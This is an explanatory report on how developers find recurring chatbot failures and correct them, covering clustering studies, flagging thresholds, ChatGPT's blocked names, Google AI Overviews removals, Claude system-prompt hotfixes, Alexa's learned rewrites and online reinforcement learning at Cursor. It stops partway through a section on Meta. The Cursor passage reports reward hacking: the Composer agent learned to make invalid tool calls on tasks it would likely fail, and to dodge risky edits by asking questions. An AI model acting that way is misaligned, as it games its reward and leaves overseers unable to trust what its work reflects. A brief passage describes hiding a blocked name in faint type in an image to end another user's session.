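To measure how well automatic grouping recovers failures, researchers need a model whose failure patterns they already know. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, used 4,900 school maths problems labelled by curriculum standard, plus maths and health questions from a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. They counted a label as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. On the school problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

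They then tested whether four automatic methods could describe these patterns without seeing the labels. Another model, o3-mini, scored the closest description of each pattern from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across models, subjects and versions of each method.

| Method | How it finds patterns | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | GPT-4o reads the failed questions and describes what they share | 2.17–4.47 |
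| D5 | GPT-4o describes how failed questions differ from those answered correctly | 1.33–3.43 |
| IntegrAI | Software clusters embeddings, and a model describes each cluster and refines the description with counterexamples | 2.40–3.25 |
| Mapper graphs | Software builds overlapping clusters of embeddings and merges some of them, and a model describes the results | 1.67–4.53 |

Descriptions that scored 4 were generally detailed enough to use, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. The scores seem reliable, since o3-mini agreed closely with a human judge on the direct method (a weighted kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

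IntegrAI is probably the method most like Clio's, and its average score never exceeded 3.25. Mapper graphs also use embeddings, and they scored 4.53 on MMLU maths but only 1.67 on MMLU health. Embeddings can therefore work in some cases, but it is hard to predict which.

Recurring failures are likely to be harder to find in open-ended chat than in these tests. Stringham and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, whereas a developer has to rely on user signals or a grader. The exam questions were also short and self-contained, and each curriculum standard had about a hundred problems on average. The scoring measured only how well each method recovered the known patterns, so it did not penalize spurious ones.

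The GPT-4o result also suggests that better models may have fewer recurring failures to find. Nearly 89% of its errors on the school problems fell outside the one known pattern, though some of those errors may share a pattern that the curriculum labels don't capture.

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) describes PALLA, a system that groups a model's invalid outputs by type of error. PALLA collects the model's outputs on a task and identifies the invalid ones with an automatic checker, such as a compiler. Once these are grouped, GPT-5.4-mini writes short programs, called filters, that recognise each recurring mistake. PALLA tests the filters on sample outputs and keeps those that catch errors without rejecting many valid outputs.

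One task was to write functions in MLIR, a formal language used inside compilers. PALLA learned filters from 50 outputs per model. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the top three filters caught 51.7% of the errors. One filter for this model recognised calls to an operation that doesn't exist in MLIR.

This was the best result among the five models on that task. Across all 20 model-task combinations, the top three filters caught between 0% and 75.5% of errors, with a median of about 37%. Even the full set of filters caught only 4% of errors in TypeScript programs written by Gemma3-12B. In most tasks, the filters also transferred poorly between models. In MLIR, they caught 69% of errors by the model they were learned from but only 24% of errors by the others. A developer who replaces a model may therefore have to repeat much of the search.

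The 51.7% figure doesn't carry over directly to chat. A compiler detects every invalid program and often identifies the type of error, but no comparable tool can check a letter to a landlord. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Still, the result is some evidence that a few kinds of mistake can account for a large share of a model's errors on a task. This suggests grouping chat failures by kind of mistake as well as by topic. A "miscounted letters" group could collect failures on thousands of different words, if a grader can recognise a miscount.

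### Ranking the groups

Once the failures are in groups, the developer has to choose which ones to investigate. Stringham and colleagues define two measures that are useful for this:

coverage = failures in the group ÷ all failures

error ratio = failures in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

If query type i makes up a share pᵢ of all queries and fails at rate fᵢ, its coverage is pᵢfᵢ/F, where F is the overall failure rate, and its error ratio is fᵢ/(1 − fᵢ). Suppose F is 2% and two query types always fail. The type that makes up 1 in 1,000 queries has a coverage of 5%. The type that makes up 1 in 10 million has a coverage of 0.0005%, so it ends up near the bottom of the list.

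Ranking by error ratio alone would not solve this problem. Both of these types have an infinite error ratio because they have no correct answers, but so does any group containing only one query that failed once. Ranking this way would leave a developer with thousands of tiny groups tied for first place. Weighting coverage by harm would move some serious rare failures up the list.

A person then has to check that the top groups are real. Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's clusters as leads for further investigation, and Anthropic does not ban accounts based on clusters alone. Checking is hard when privacy rules mean the analyst can't read the conversations. The outside researchers in Anthropic's 2026 programme first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the transcripts. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

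A group's name can also mislead people. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, then asked them to predict when it would fail. Eighteen improved overall, but the participants' accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit the questions. The participants were not developers, but the result is a good reason to attach real examples to a group when privacy allows.

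### Flagging thresholds

A flagging threshold is the number of occurrences a pattern needs before the system reports it. The expected number of detected failures from query type i is

λ = N × s × pᵢ × fᵢ × r

where N is the number of queries in the log, s is the fraction of the log that the system examines, and r is the chance that a signal or grader catches a failure.

Suppose the log contains a million queries and the threshold is 10. Assume the query type always fails and the grader catches every failure, so fᵢ and r are both 1. The table shows the expected count and the chance of reaching the threshold if occurrences are independent and the count follows a Poisson distribution.

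| Traffic share | Expected in the whole log | Chance of 10 or more | Expected in a 1% sample | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10 | 54% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | 1 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 54% | 0.1 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | Almost 0 | 0.001 | Almost 0 |

With the whole log, the system will almost certainly flag a pattern that occurs 1 time in 10,000. With a 1% sample and the same threshold, the system will almost certainly miss that pattern. A 95% chance of detection requires a λ of about 15.7, which corresponds to a share of roughly 1 in 64,000 with the whole log and 1 in 640 with the sample. A low reporting rate has the same effect as sampling. If only 1 in 100 affected users clicks thumbs-down, r is 0.01 and the counts match those for the 1% sample, even when the developer reads every report.

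Lowering the threshold to 1 would help only slightly with the rarest pattern in the table, which has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a log of this size. It would also produce many more false alarms. Even a threshold of 10 is too low for large groups, because a grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers will produce about ten false flags for every 1,000 good answers in a group. The developer therefore needs to count flags and also compare the group's flag rate with the grader's usual error rate.

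Examining more traffic helps more than lowering the threshold. On a service that handles a billion queries a day, a pattern that appears in 1 in 10 million queries occurs about a hundred times daily, so it would pass a threshold of 10 if the system examined every query. With a 1% sample, the system would have to keep and combine about ten days of results to reach that threshold. At Clio's estimated cost, processing a billion conversations of average length would cost about $490,000 a day, compared with $4,900 for a 1% sample.

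Actual runs have been much smaller. The outside researchers' studies of Claude each used about 250,000 conversations. If the minimum cluster size were 50, as in *CLIOPATRA*'s example, a pattern would have to appear in about 1 in 5,000 conversations to be visible.

How broadly failures are grouped can matter even more than the size of the sample. In a log of a million queries, practically none of the 10,000 failing letter-counting questions from earlier, each with a share of 1 in 10 million, would reach a threshold of 10 separately. As one group, they would produce about 1,000 failures in the whole log and 10 in a 1% sample. Wrong birthdays of obscure people could form a similar group, but only if the grader can tell that the dates are wrong.

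## What do developers correct by hand?

Once someone confirms that a group of failures is real, the developer has to decide what to change. A manual correction is a change a person makes to the system in response to a particular failure. Its scope is the set of queries whose answers it changes, which can range from a single wording to nearly everything users send. The main kinds, from narrowest to broadest, are an exception for one query, a block on a word or name, the removal of a feature for a class of queries, a line in the system prompt, and new training examples.

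### Exceptions for single queries

The simplest example comes from ordinary search. In *Search management takes pressure off algorithms (daily search tip)*, Turnbull imagines an engineer whose improved search system treats "purple" in the query "purple mattress" as a colour rather than a mattress brand. The query is popular and the launch is the next day. The engineer can try to train a better model or add a rule for this one query. Turnbull says he has become more accepting of such rules the longer he has worked in search. A model that is right 99% of the time still frustrates users the other 1% of the time, and he would rather not distort the model to fix one-off problems.

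A rule like this probably takes minutes to write and doesn't affect the answers to other queries, but each rule adds maintenance work later. If the shop stopped selling the Purple brand, the rule would keep sending customers to that brand until someone deleted the rule. A rule for a rare query also takes as much work as one for a common query but corrects far fewer answers.

For a chatbot, the equivalent is a stored answer to one question, such as the one some people suspect OpenAI of adding for "strawberry".

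### Blocked names

In November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT gave an error message and ended the session whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, so the block was evidently not in the model. Ars Technica attributed it to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user sees it.

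The name of Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first on the list. He threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, within the 28 days he had given it. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that a reader pointed out the block about a month after the threat. OpenAI did not explain the list to Ars Technica, so the reasons for the other names are partly guesswork. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, but he said that OpenAI had never contacted him.

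Presumably few people asked ChatGPT about Hood, so a ranking of errors by traffic would have put his near the bottom. He got a correction because the harm to him was serious and his lawyer had set a deadline for fixing it. Most people a chatbot describes wrongly have neither publicity nor a legal threat to help them.

The filter was quick to add, but it blocked true statements along with false ones, and it applied to everyone with the same name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants to sort a class list that includes a David Mayer. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an attacker could stop another person's session by hiding the name in faint type in an image.

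OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer" and said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, so at least one entry was not a deliberate decision by a person. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names stayed blocked after that update. Hood's block had by then lasted about a year and a half. A newer model might no longer have made the false claim about him, but users could not find out because the filter stopped every answer that named him. Someone at OpenAI would have had to test the unfiltered model and remove his name from the list.

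### AI Overviews in May 2024

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Users soon posted screenshots of overviews that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. On 24 May, The Verge (2024) reported that many overviews were disappearing soon after users posted them because Google was "racing to manually disable AI Overviews for specific searches". According to Business Insider, a Google spokesperson said the company was "taking swift action" to remove overviews on certain queries where its content policies called for it.

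Google then published its own account, writing that "we don't simply 'fix' queries one by one" and that it works on updates for broad sets of queries, including ones it has not seen yet. This is compatible with the press reports, because the word "simply" does not rule out individual removals, and Google also mentions established processes for removing responses that break its policies.

More broadly, Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries and limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could give misleading advice. It also added "triggering restrictions", which stop overviews from appearing for kinds of query where they had not been helpful. It already aimed not to show overviews for hard news, and it tightened the rules for health.

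Google can restrict which queries trigger an overview without repairing the model, and the restriction can cover queries that nobody has sent yet. However, users also lose the overviews that were correct. This loss is fairly small for a search engine, which still shows the ordinary results, but larger for a chatbot, which has nothing else to show when it declines to answer.

It is hard to tell how much Google switched off. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports an estimate by BrightEdge, a marketing company, that the share of search results with overviews fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures and said BrightEdge had looked at a narrow set of queries.

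#### The rocks question

One of the failing queries was "How many rocks should I eat?" Google says that practically nobody had asked this before the screenshots went viral. Hardly any serious web pages discuss the question, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, and the system based its overview on that page.

The query had almost no traffic until people shared the bad answer and many others typed it in to see for themselves. By then, a correction affected many users. Google had tested before launch with adversarial testers, samples of typical queries and a trial on live traffic, but had not caught the failure. A sample of typical queries would almost never include this one.

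Google also reported that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than 1 in every 7 million unique queries with an overview, or about 0.000014%. This figure covers only the answers that Google found to be harmful, obscene or otherwise against policy, so it leaves out errors such as a wrong date. It also counts unique queries, so a query that one person sent has the same weight as a query that a million people sent. The overall failure rate F weights each query type by its traffic, so the two numbers could differ greatly even if both counted the same kind of failure.

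#### Removals that did not last

The glue advice came back in June 2024, when The Verge found that a Google search for how much glue to put on pizza produced the same recommendation, now citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Roytburg and her colleagues at Fortune then tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue and got no overview, so Google may have intervened again. A correction to a system that reads the web can stop working when someone publishes a new page, even one about the original failure.

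Google had a similar case in January 2026. The Guardian reported that overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" listed numbers without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so seriously ill people might think their results were normal. Later that month, the overviews for that query and a similar one about liver function tests were gone. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’* notes that "lft reference range" still produced one. A few hours after the Guardian published this, searches for such variations no longer returned overviews, according to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*.

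Google said that it does not comment on individual removals. Its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) reported that other health overviews, on cancer and mental health, stayed up because Google judged that they linked to reputable sources. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removals but objected that Google could "just shut off" one search result without dealing with health overviews as a whole. The second removal was fast, which supports her point, since reporters had in effect given Google the list of wordings to remove.

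A study at Queensland University of Technology suggests that well-known topics may be corrected by hand more often. In January 2026, researchers there collected Google's AI overviews for searches about two conspiracy theories. The overviews generally rejected the older and better-known theory, that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme. The researchers note that Google had previously demoted conspiracy material on that subject. Overviews about "15-minute cities", a planning idea that some people see as a surveillance plot, sometimes repeated the surveillance claims. The study, described in ČT24's *Přehledy od AI v Googlu mohou podporovat šíření konspirací, popsala studie*, covers only two topics, so the difference could have other causes.

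### The accuracy of AI Overviews in 2026

These corrections don't show how often ordinary overviews are wrong. Oumi, an AI company, measured this at the request of the New York Times. It took its searches from SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered correctly, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited pages supported every statement. Of the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess in early 2026, about 91% had the right answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

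Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble real searches and contains some wrong answers. The Decoder calculated that a 9% error rate would mean millions of wrong answers per hour at Google's scale, but this assumes that users' searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions. The 1,609 overviews cover fewer than half of the questions because Oumi left out those with no overview or with citations it could not trace.

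The latest independent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) from Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 verifiable claims. The cited pages contradicted or did not support 11.0% of the claims. This figure measures agreement with the sources, not correctness, since a page can be wrong and an unsupported claim can be true. Oumi found that 33% of claims lacked support, but it used different questions and compared each claim only with the passages that Google had highlighted on the cited pages.

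The audit covers trending topics, which are by definition popular, so it provides little evidence about rare queries. SimpleQA's questions are closer to rare queries, but they are all short and factual. Neither figure would change noticeably if Google removed the overview for one embarrassing search.

The audit also gives some idea of where Google still withholds overviews. They appeared on 13.7% of all the searches, 46.1% of those about hobbies and leisure, and 7.5% of those about politics (WashU, 2026). Some of this gap may come from how people phrase searches, because nearly 65% of searches worded as questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of the others. But we would also expect a low rate for politics if Google restricts whole subjects.

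### Lines in the system prompt

A developer can also correct a chatbot by adding an instruction to its system prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, which makes these corrections unusually easy to follow. The prompt for Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, included an instruction to number each letter before answering when asked to count letters. Models often give the standard answer to a famous puzzle even when the user has changed a detail, so the prompt also instructed Claude to quote every condition of such a puzzle word for word before answering. O'Reilly reproduces both instructions and calls them hotfixes, the software term for quick repairs.

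Breunig (2025) compared this prompt with the one for the next generation, Claude 4, and found that all the hotfixes were gone. The new model still answered the "strawberry" question correctly. He concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the behaviour into the model and no longer needed the instructions. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not confirm it. A generally more capable model might also have learned to count without any special training.

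The Claude 4 prompt added an instruction not to open with praise for the user's question. Breunig links it to a version of GPT-4o that had flattered users excessively about a month earlier. He thinks Anthropic had too little time left to train against the problem, so it used the prompt. He describes a cycle in which a company notices a behaviour, adds an instruction, and then trains the correction into the next model. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, similarly suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do.

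Developers can also use prompts to supply facts newer than the training data. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Claude's training data ended before this, so Claude might have told users who asked about the suspension that it hadn't happened. *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* (Willison, 2026) quotes a notice in the prompt that gives the dates and tells Claude to confirm them.

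These lines become unnecessary once a new model has learned the same information in training. For example, Anthropic removed a clarification about Donald Trump's presidency in April 2026, when it released Opus 4.7 with training data up to January 2026 (Willison, 2026). A leftover line may be harmless, but it can also contradict the newer model's training data.

Changing the prompt requires no training, so a developer can do it at any time. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Claude Haiku 4.5 has one prompt from October 2025 and another from January 2026. But the model has to process the letter-counting instruction, which is roughly 50 tokens long, in every conversation, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with counting. On a billion queries a day, that comes to 50 billion tokens, though providers can save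 much of the work by caching the prompt. Breunig put the full Claude 4 prompt at about 23,000 tokens, or over 11% of all the text the model could take in at once, so there isn't room for a line about every rare failure.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these updates do not apply to the API, so a company that builds its own product on Claude does not get them.

### New training examples

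The broadest manual correction is to write examples of good answers and train the model on them. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 from early 2022, about 40 contractors wrote answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained the main model to produce answers that would rank highly.

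The contractors can write only a tiny fraction of the answers that users will need, so the method depends on the model applying the examples to other queries. This method is also slower than changing a prompt. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 ten weeks after Opus 4.6, and a correction that misses one release has to wait for the next. Training on the examples can also have side effects. One GPT-3 user complained that the newer model wrote dry, boring fiction. Facts learned this way go out of date, and a developer can't remove the effect of an example as easily as a line in a prompt.

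### The GPT-3 dispute of March 2022

Outsiders can find it difficult to tell which kind of correction a company has made. Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, ran into this problem with GPT-3 after publishing some of its worst answers in January 2022. He asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV.

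In March, a student sent Smith OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, which mentioned the 40 contractors. Smith tried his old questions again on 18 March and got sensible answers. He then made up new ones that GPT-3 answered badly or evasively, and by the next day those answers had improved too. When he asked whether he should use random numbers to grade his students, the reply on 18 March was that there was "no definitive answer", but on 19 March it was that he should not. In *The AI Illusion*, published by Mind Matters, Smith concluded that the contractors were cleaning up the answers by hand, and compared GPT-3 to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside.

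Overnight, GPT-3 had begun recommending a match over a bat for starting a campfire. But when Smith reworded the question to ask whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, the response was that there was no definitive answer. He took this as confirmation that someone had corrected only the exact questions he had sent.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, publicised the claim on his blog, under a title about an army of humans fixing GPT-3's bad answers. Some readers disputed it, pointing out that GPT-3 draws its answers at random. One asked the campfire question repeatedly and got good and bad answers from the same model. Others said that OpenAI received far too many queries for people to rewrite the answers within a day. A co-author of the GPT-3 paper who had since left OpenAI also disputed the story.

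Smith had a reasonable reply to the point about randomness. He had repeated many of the questions, and GPT-3 kept giving one answer on 18 March and a different one on 19 March. Random draws from an unchanged model would not usually produce that pattern.

Katyanna Quach, a reporter at The Register, then asked OpenAI. A spokesperson told her that "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers." Smith accepted that he was wrong, though he still found the overnight change puzzling. Gelman changed his title and added a correction.

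Commenters found a better explanation for the change. Smith had probably used OpenAI's older model, text-davinci-001, on 18 March and its newer one, text-davinci-002, on 19 March. When commenters put his questions to both, the older model's answers resembled those from the first day and the newer model's resembled those from the second. The older model hedged more, which explains the many replies about there being no definitive answer. Nobody had a record of Smith's settings, but a change of model accounts for nearly everything he saw, including the repeated answers.

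The explanation does not rule out human-written answers in the newer model's training data. Another user asked text-davinci-002 many times whether grape juice tastes better with sour milk and always got the same answer as Smith, even at the highest temperature. The model also rejected grape juice with sour cream but gave evasive answers about wine with sour cream. The user suspected that the model had learned some answers directly from people. That would be correction through training, rather than by contractors rewriting answers overnight.

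### Distinguishing a patch from a new model

Smith's experiment had too few controls to distinguish a patch for particular questions from a change of model. The first control is to use a fixed model version, which OpenAI's API allowed users to choose by name, although the name did not guarantee that the model would never change. At temperature 0, a new answer from the same version would be a sign that someone had changed something.

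If the temperature is higher, the tester needs many samples. In January, GPT-3 answered Smith's question about the stairs correctly once in four tries. If it was right a quarter of the time, it would give two right answers in a row 1 time in 16, so the two good answers he got in March are weak evidence of any change. At that rate, ten right answers in a row would happen by chance about once in a million attempts.

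Questions that nobody has sent before are especially useful for comparing versions of a model. The tester can write a new set and put it to the old and new versions on the same day, starting with the new one. Developers could not have patched the answers in advance, so if the new version does better, the model itself has improved.

| Check | Expected after a patch for one question | Expected after a switch to a better model |
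|---|---|---|
| Same question, same version, temperature 0 | The answer can change | The answer stays the same |
| Questions nobody has sent before | No improvement | Many answers improve |
| Rewordings of the corrected question | Most still fail | Many improve along with the original |
| Unrelated questions | No change | Wording and tone often change too |

Smith's campfire test belongs in the third row, but it was a single question. Text-davinci-002 was better than its predecessor but still far from perfect, so one failure on a new wording fits both explanations. Correcting a model through training can also give mixed results, because the model may learn the example better than its rewordings.

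Comparing a chat service with its API can help locate a correction, as it did for the blocked names, and could also show the effect of a line in a system prompt.

Users who tried "cranberry" after OpenAI's "strawberry" announcement in 2026 could use only the rewording test. ChatGPT's users cannot set the temperature or read the full instructions the model receives, so they could not tell whether OpenAI had stored an answer. During the GPT-3 dispute, Gelman suggested that OpenAI publish a log of its changes, including any questions it had corrected by hand. Anthropic's published prompts disclose some of this information for Claude, but they leave out the versions used when web search is on and the examples Anthropic adds in training.

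## Can repeated failures be corrected without annotators?

When a request fails, some people rephrase it and succeed, and their wording can help others with the same problem. Amazon used this idea to correct its voice assistant Alexa well before ChatGPT. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which had by then been running for over nine months.

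Alexa first turned speech into text, and then a separate component worked out what the customer wanted. Either step could go wrong. For example, Alexa could transcribe a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "play maj and dragons". Developers could correct such errors by writing rules, or by paying annotators to label the right wording and retraining the models. Amazon instead had software learn rewrites from its logs. A rewrite is a query that the system silently substitutes for one known to fail. Alexa didn't ask customers to confirm rewrites, because asking would have annoyed them further.

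### How Alexa learned rewrites

The system repeated these steps every day on three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers:

1. It divided the logs into sessions. A session is a series of requests from one customer to one device, with at most 45 seconds between one request and the next.
2. It mapped each request to an interpretation, a structured record of what Alexa took the request to mean. "Play despicable me" became a request to play music with the album name "despicable me".
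3. It marked how each session ended. A session failed if the customer cut Alexa off with a word like "stop", or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle the request. All other sessions counted as successes.
4. It counted how often each interpretation led to each other interpretation or to an end state, and turned the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one.
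5. For each starting interpretation, it scored every interpretation that customers could reach from there, and chose the one with the highest score. If the starting interpretation itself scored highest, Alexa left the request alone.

The score of a candidate t is

score(t) = P(success straight after t) × expected number of visits to t

In a chain without loops, the expected number of visits is just the probability of reaching t.

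Suppose three customers want Ella Fitzgerald's recording of "Paper Moon", and Alexa hears "play paper moan" (request A) each time. Request B, "play paper moon", starts a different song, and request C is "play paper moon by Ella Fitzgerald".

| Customer | Requests | End of session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Success |
| 2 | A, C | Success |
| 3 | A, B, "stop" | Failure |

After A, two of the three customers went to B and one went to C, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. After B, one went to C and one failed, so each has a probability of 1/2. The chance of reaching C from A is 1/3 directly plus 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 through B, or 2/3 in total. Both customers who reached C succeeded, so C scores 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. A and B score zero because no session succeeded straight after either of them. The system therefore rewrites A to C, even though B was the most common rephrasing.

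The real chain had about a million interpretations, too many for an exact solution. About 97% of them led to an end state within a few steps, so the system followed paths only to a depth of five.

### Safeguards and results

Three sessions would be far too little evidence in practice. Ponnusamy and colleagues required a minimum number of customers and interactions, though they don't give the figures. They also compared how often each request failed with and without its rewrite, and dropped the rewrite if it failed significantly more often at the 1% level. They used a separate model to identify failures.

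The test alone does little to protect rare requests. Suppose a request fails 30% of the time and a bad rewrite raises this to 50%. With a two-sided test, the system needs about 80 uses of each version to have even odds of detecting the difference. A bad rewrite of a request that customers make twice a year would almost never fail the test, so the system also needs the minimum.

Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites accurate. In a production test of more than two weeks, rewriting cut the failure rate by more than 30%. This figure compares rewriting with no rewriting, so it doesn't mean Alexa as a whole failed 30% less often. Three months after launch, rewrites that significantly improved results outnumbered those that significantly worsened them by 11.8 to 1. The ratio leaves out rewrites whose effect was too uncertain to classify, which probably include most of the rarely used ones.

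Some of the bad rewrites changed what the customer had asked for. For example, Alexa rewrote a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" to "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that customers had settled for something similar after such requests had failed for a while. The system now wrote the corrections, but annotators still checked a sample of traffic every week.

### The minimum and rare requests

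The minimum excludes most of the tail by design, because a request that only three customers have ever made can't provide reliable probabilities.

Mapping requests to interpretations allows some rare queries to reach the minimum number of customers. If the minimum is 50 and ten wordings of a request each come from eight customers, none of the wordings qualifies separately. But if Alexa interprets them all the same way, they form one entry with 80 customers. This helps with rare wordings of common requests, but not with requests that hardly anyone makes in any wording, such as one for an obscure song.

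The live system also could not rewrite a new wording at first, because it looked up the exact text of each request in a database of rewrites. Ponnusamy and colleagues tested a neural network that could rewrite any request, including new ones, but its accuracy was only 55.2%, compared with 93.4% for the Markov chain on the same requests.

### When a correction removes its own evidence

When a rewrite works, customers stop rephrasing the request, so the system loses the evidence it learned the rewrite from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "play theme", a mishearing of a request for Lorde's song "Team". Once the system learns to rewrite it, customers hear the right song. The logs then show "play theme" followed by success, so a later update classifies the request as needing no rewrite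 and removes the rewrite. The failures return, customers start rephrasing again, and the cycle repeats.

Treating every rewrite as though the customer had said it creates the opposite problem. If Alexa wrongly rewrites "play la da dee" to "play lady", the customer appears in the logs to have switched from the first request to the second. This makes the original request look worse than it is, and the bad rewrite can stay in place for a long time.

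The 2022 system gave each rewrite a weight based on its record:

α = P(success rate with the rewrite > success rate without it)

The system represented each success rate by a Beta distribution, which is wide when there are few observations and narrow when there are many. A rewrite counted as a real step in the chain when its weight α was close to 1, and was mostly ignored when α was close to 0. The system also reduced a rewrite's influence when the customer followed it with a similar request, which suggests that Alexa had still misunderstood.

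When the system had too little data on a rewrite from an individual customer, it used data from all customers. If that was also too sparse, it used the results of similar changes, such as adding an artist's name. It treated data as too sparse only when the confidence interval for the success rate was wider than 0.588. Under the formula it used, five observations always give a narrower interval than that, so the system accepted quite weak evidence.

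In offline tests, the new system improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 27.45%. This area measures how well a system finds good rewrites without accepting bad ones. With retraining on new feedback, the old system got worse and the new one improved. In about six weeks of live testing, the new system had 25.78% fewer failures than the old one in English, 31.22% fewer in French, and between 22.73% and 28.06% fewer in the other four languages.

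Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles with rare and highly personal rewrites, for which Amazon relied on other components. It can also react slowly when a very common rewrite suddenly stops working, because the rewrite's many past successes can outweigh the new failures until a great many customers have had a bad result.

Other corrections can hide the evidence needed to evaluate them, as OpenAI's filter on Brian Hood's name did. A developer can avoid this by leaving a small random share of traffic uncorrected, but the people in that share still get the failures.

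### Training on users' reactions

Rewriting works best for short requests that many people repeat. A chatbot may answer a clear request wrongly, so rewording the request doesn't always help. Even in search, the software company Lucidworks has deprecated its feature for rewriting underperforming queries and recommends a newer search method based partly on neural networks.

Some developers now train the model itself on users' reactions. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software gives each answer a numerical reward and adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Unlike a table of rewrites, this training can change answers to queries nobody has sent before.

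The code editor Cursor does this with Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

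0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when p is above 25%. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases an updated version and collects new data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit apparently came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

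*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes using a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for regressions. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and the company reported them without margins of error.

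Training on live reactions also produced reward hacking, where a model earns a higher reward without doing the job better. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer was therefore not penalized for invalid calls, and it learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

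Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live training, because real users with work to do will notice it. This is plausible for code, since bad code often visibly fails to run. But in conversation, people may like an answer that is bad for them.

#### Hearts on Meta AI

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tested a chat model trained on heart reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot left a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers trained a second model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward to train the chat model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

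They compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

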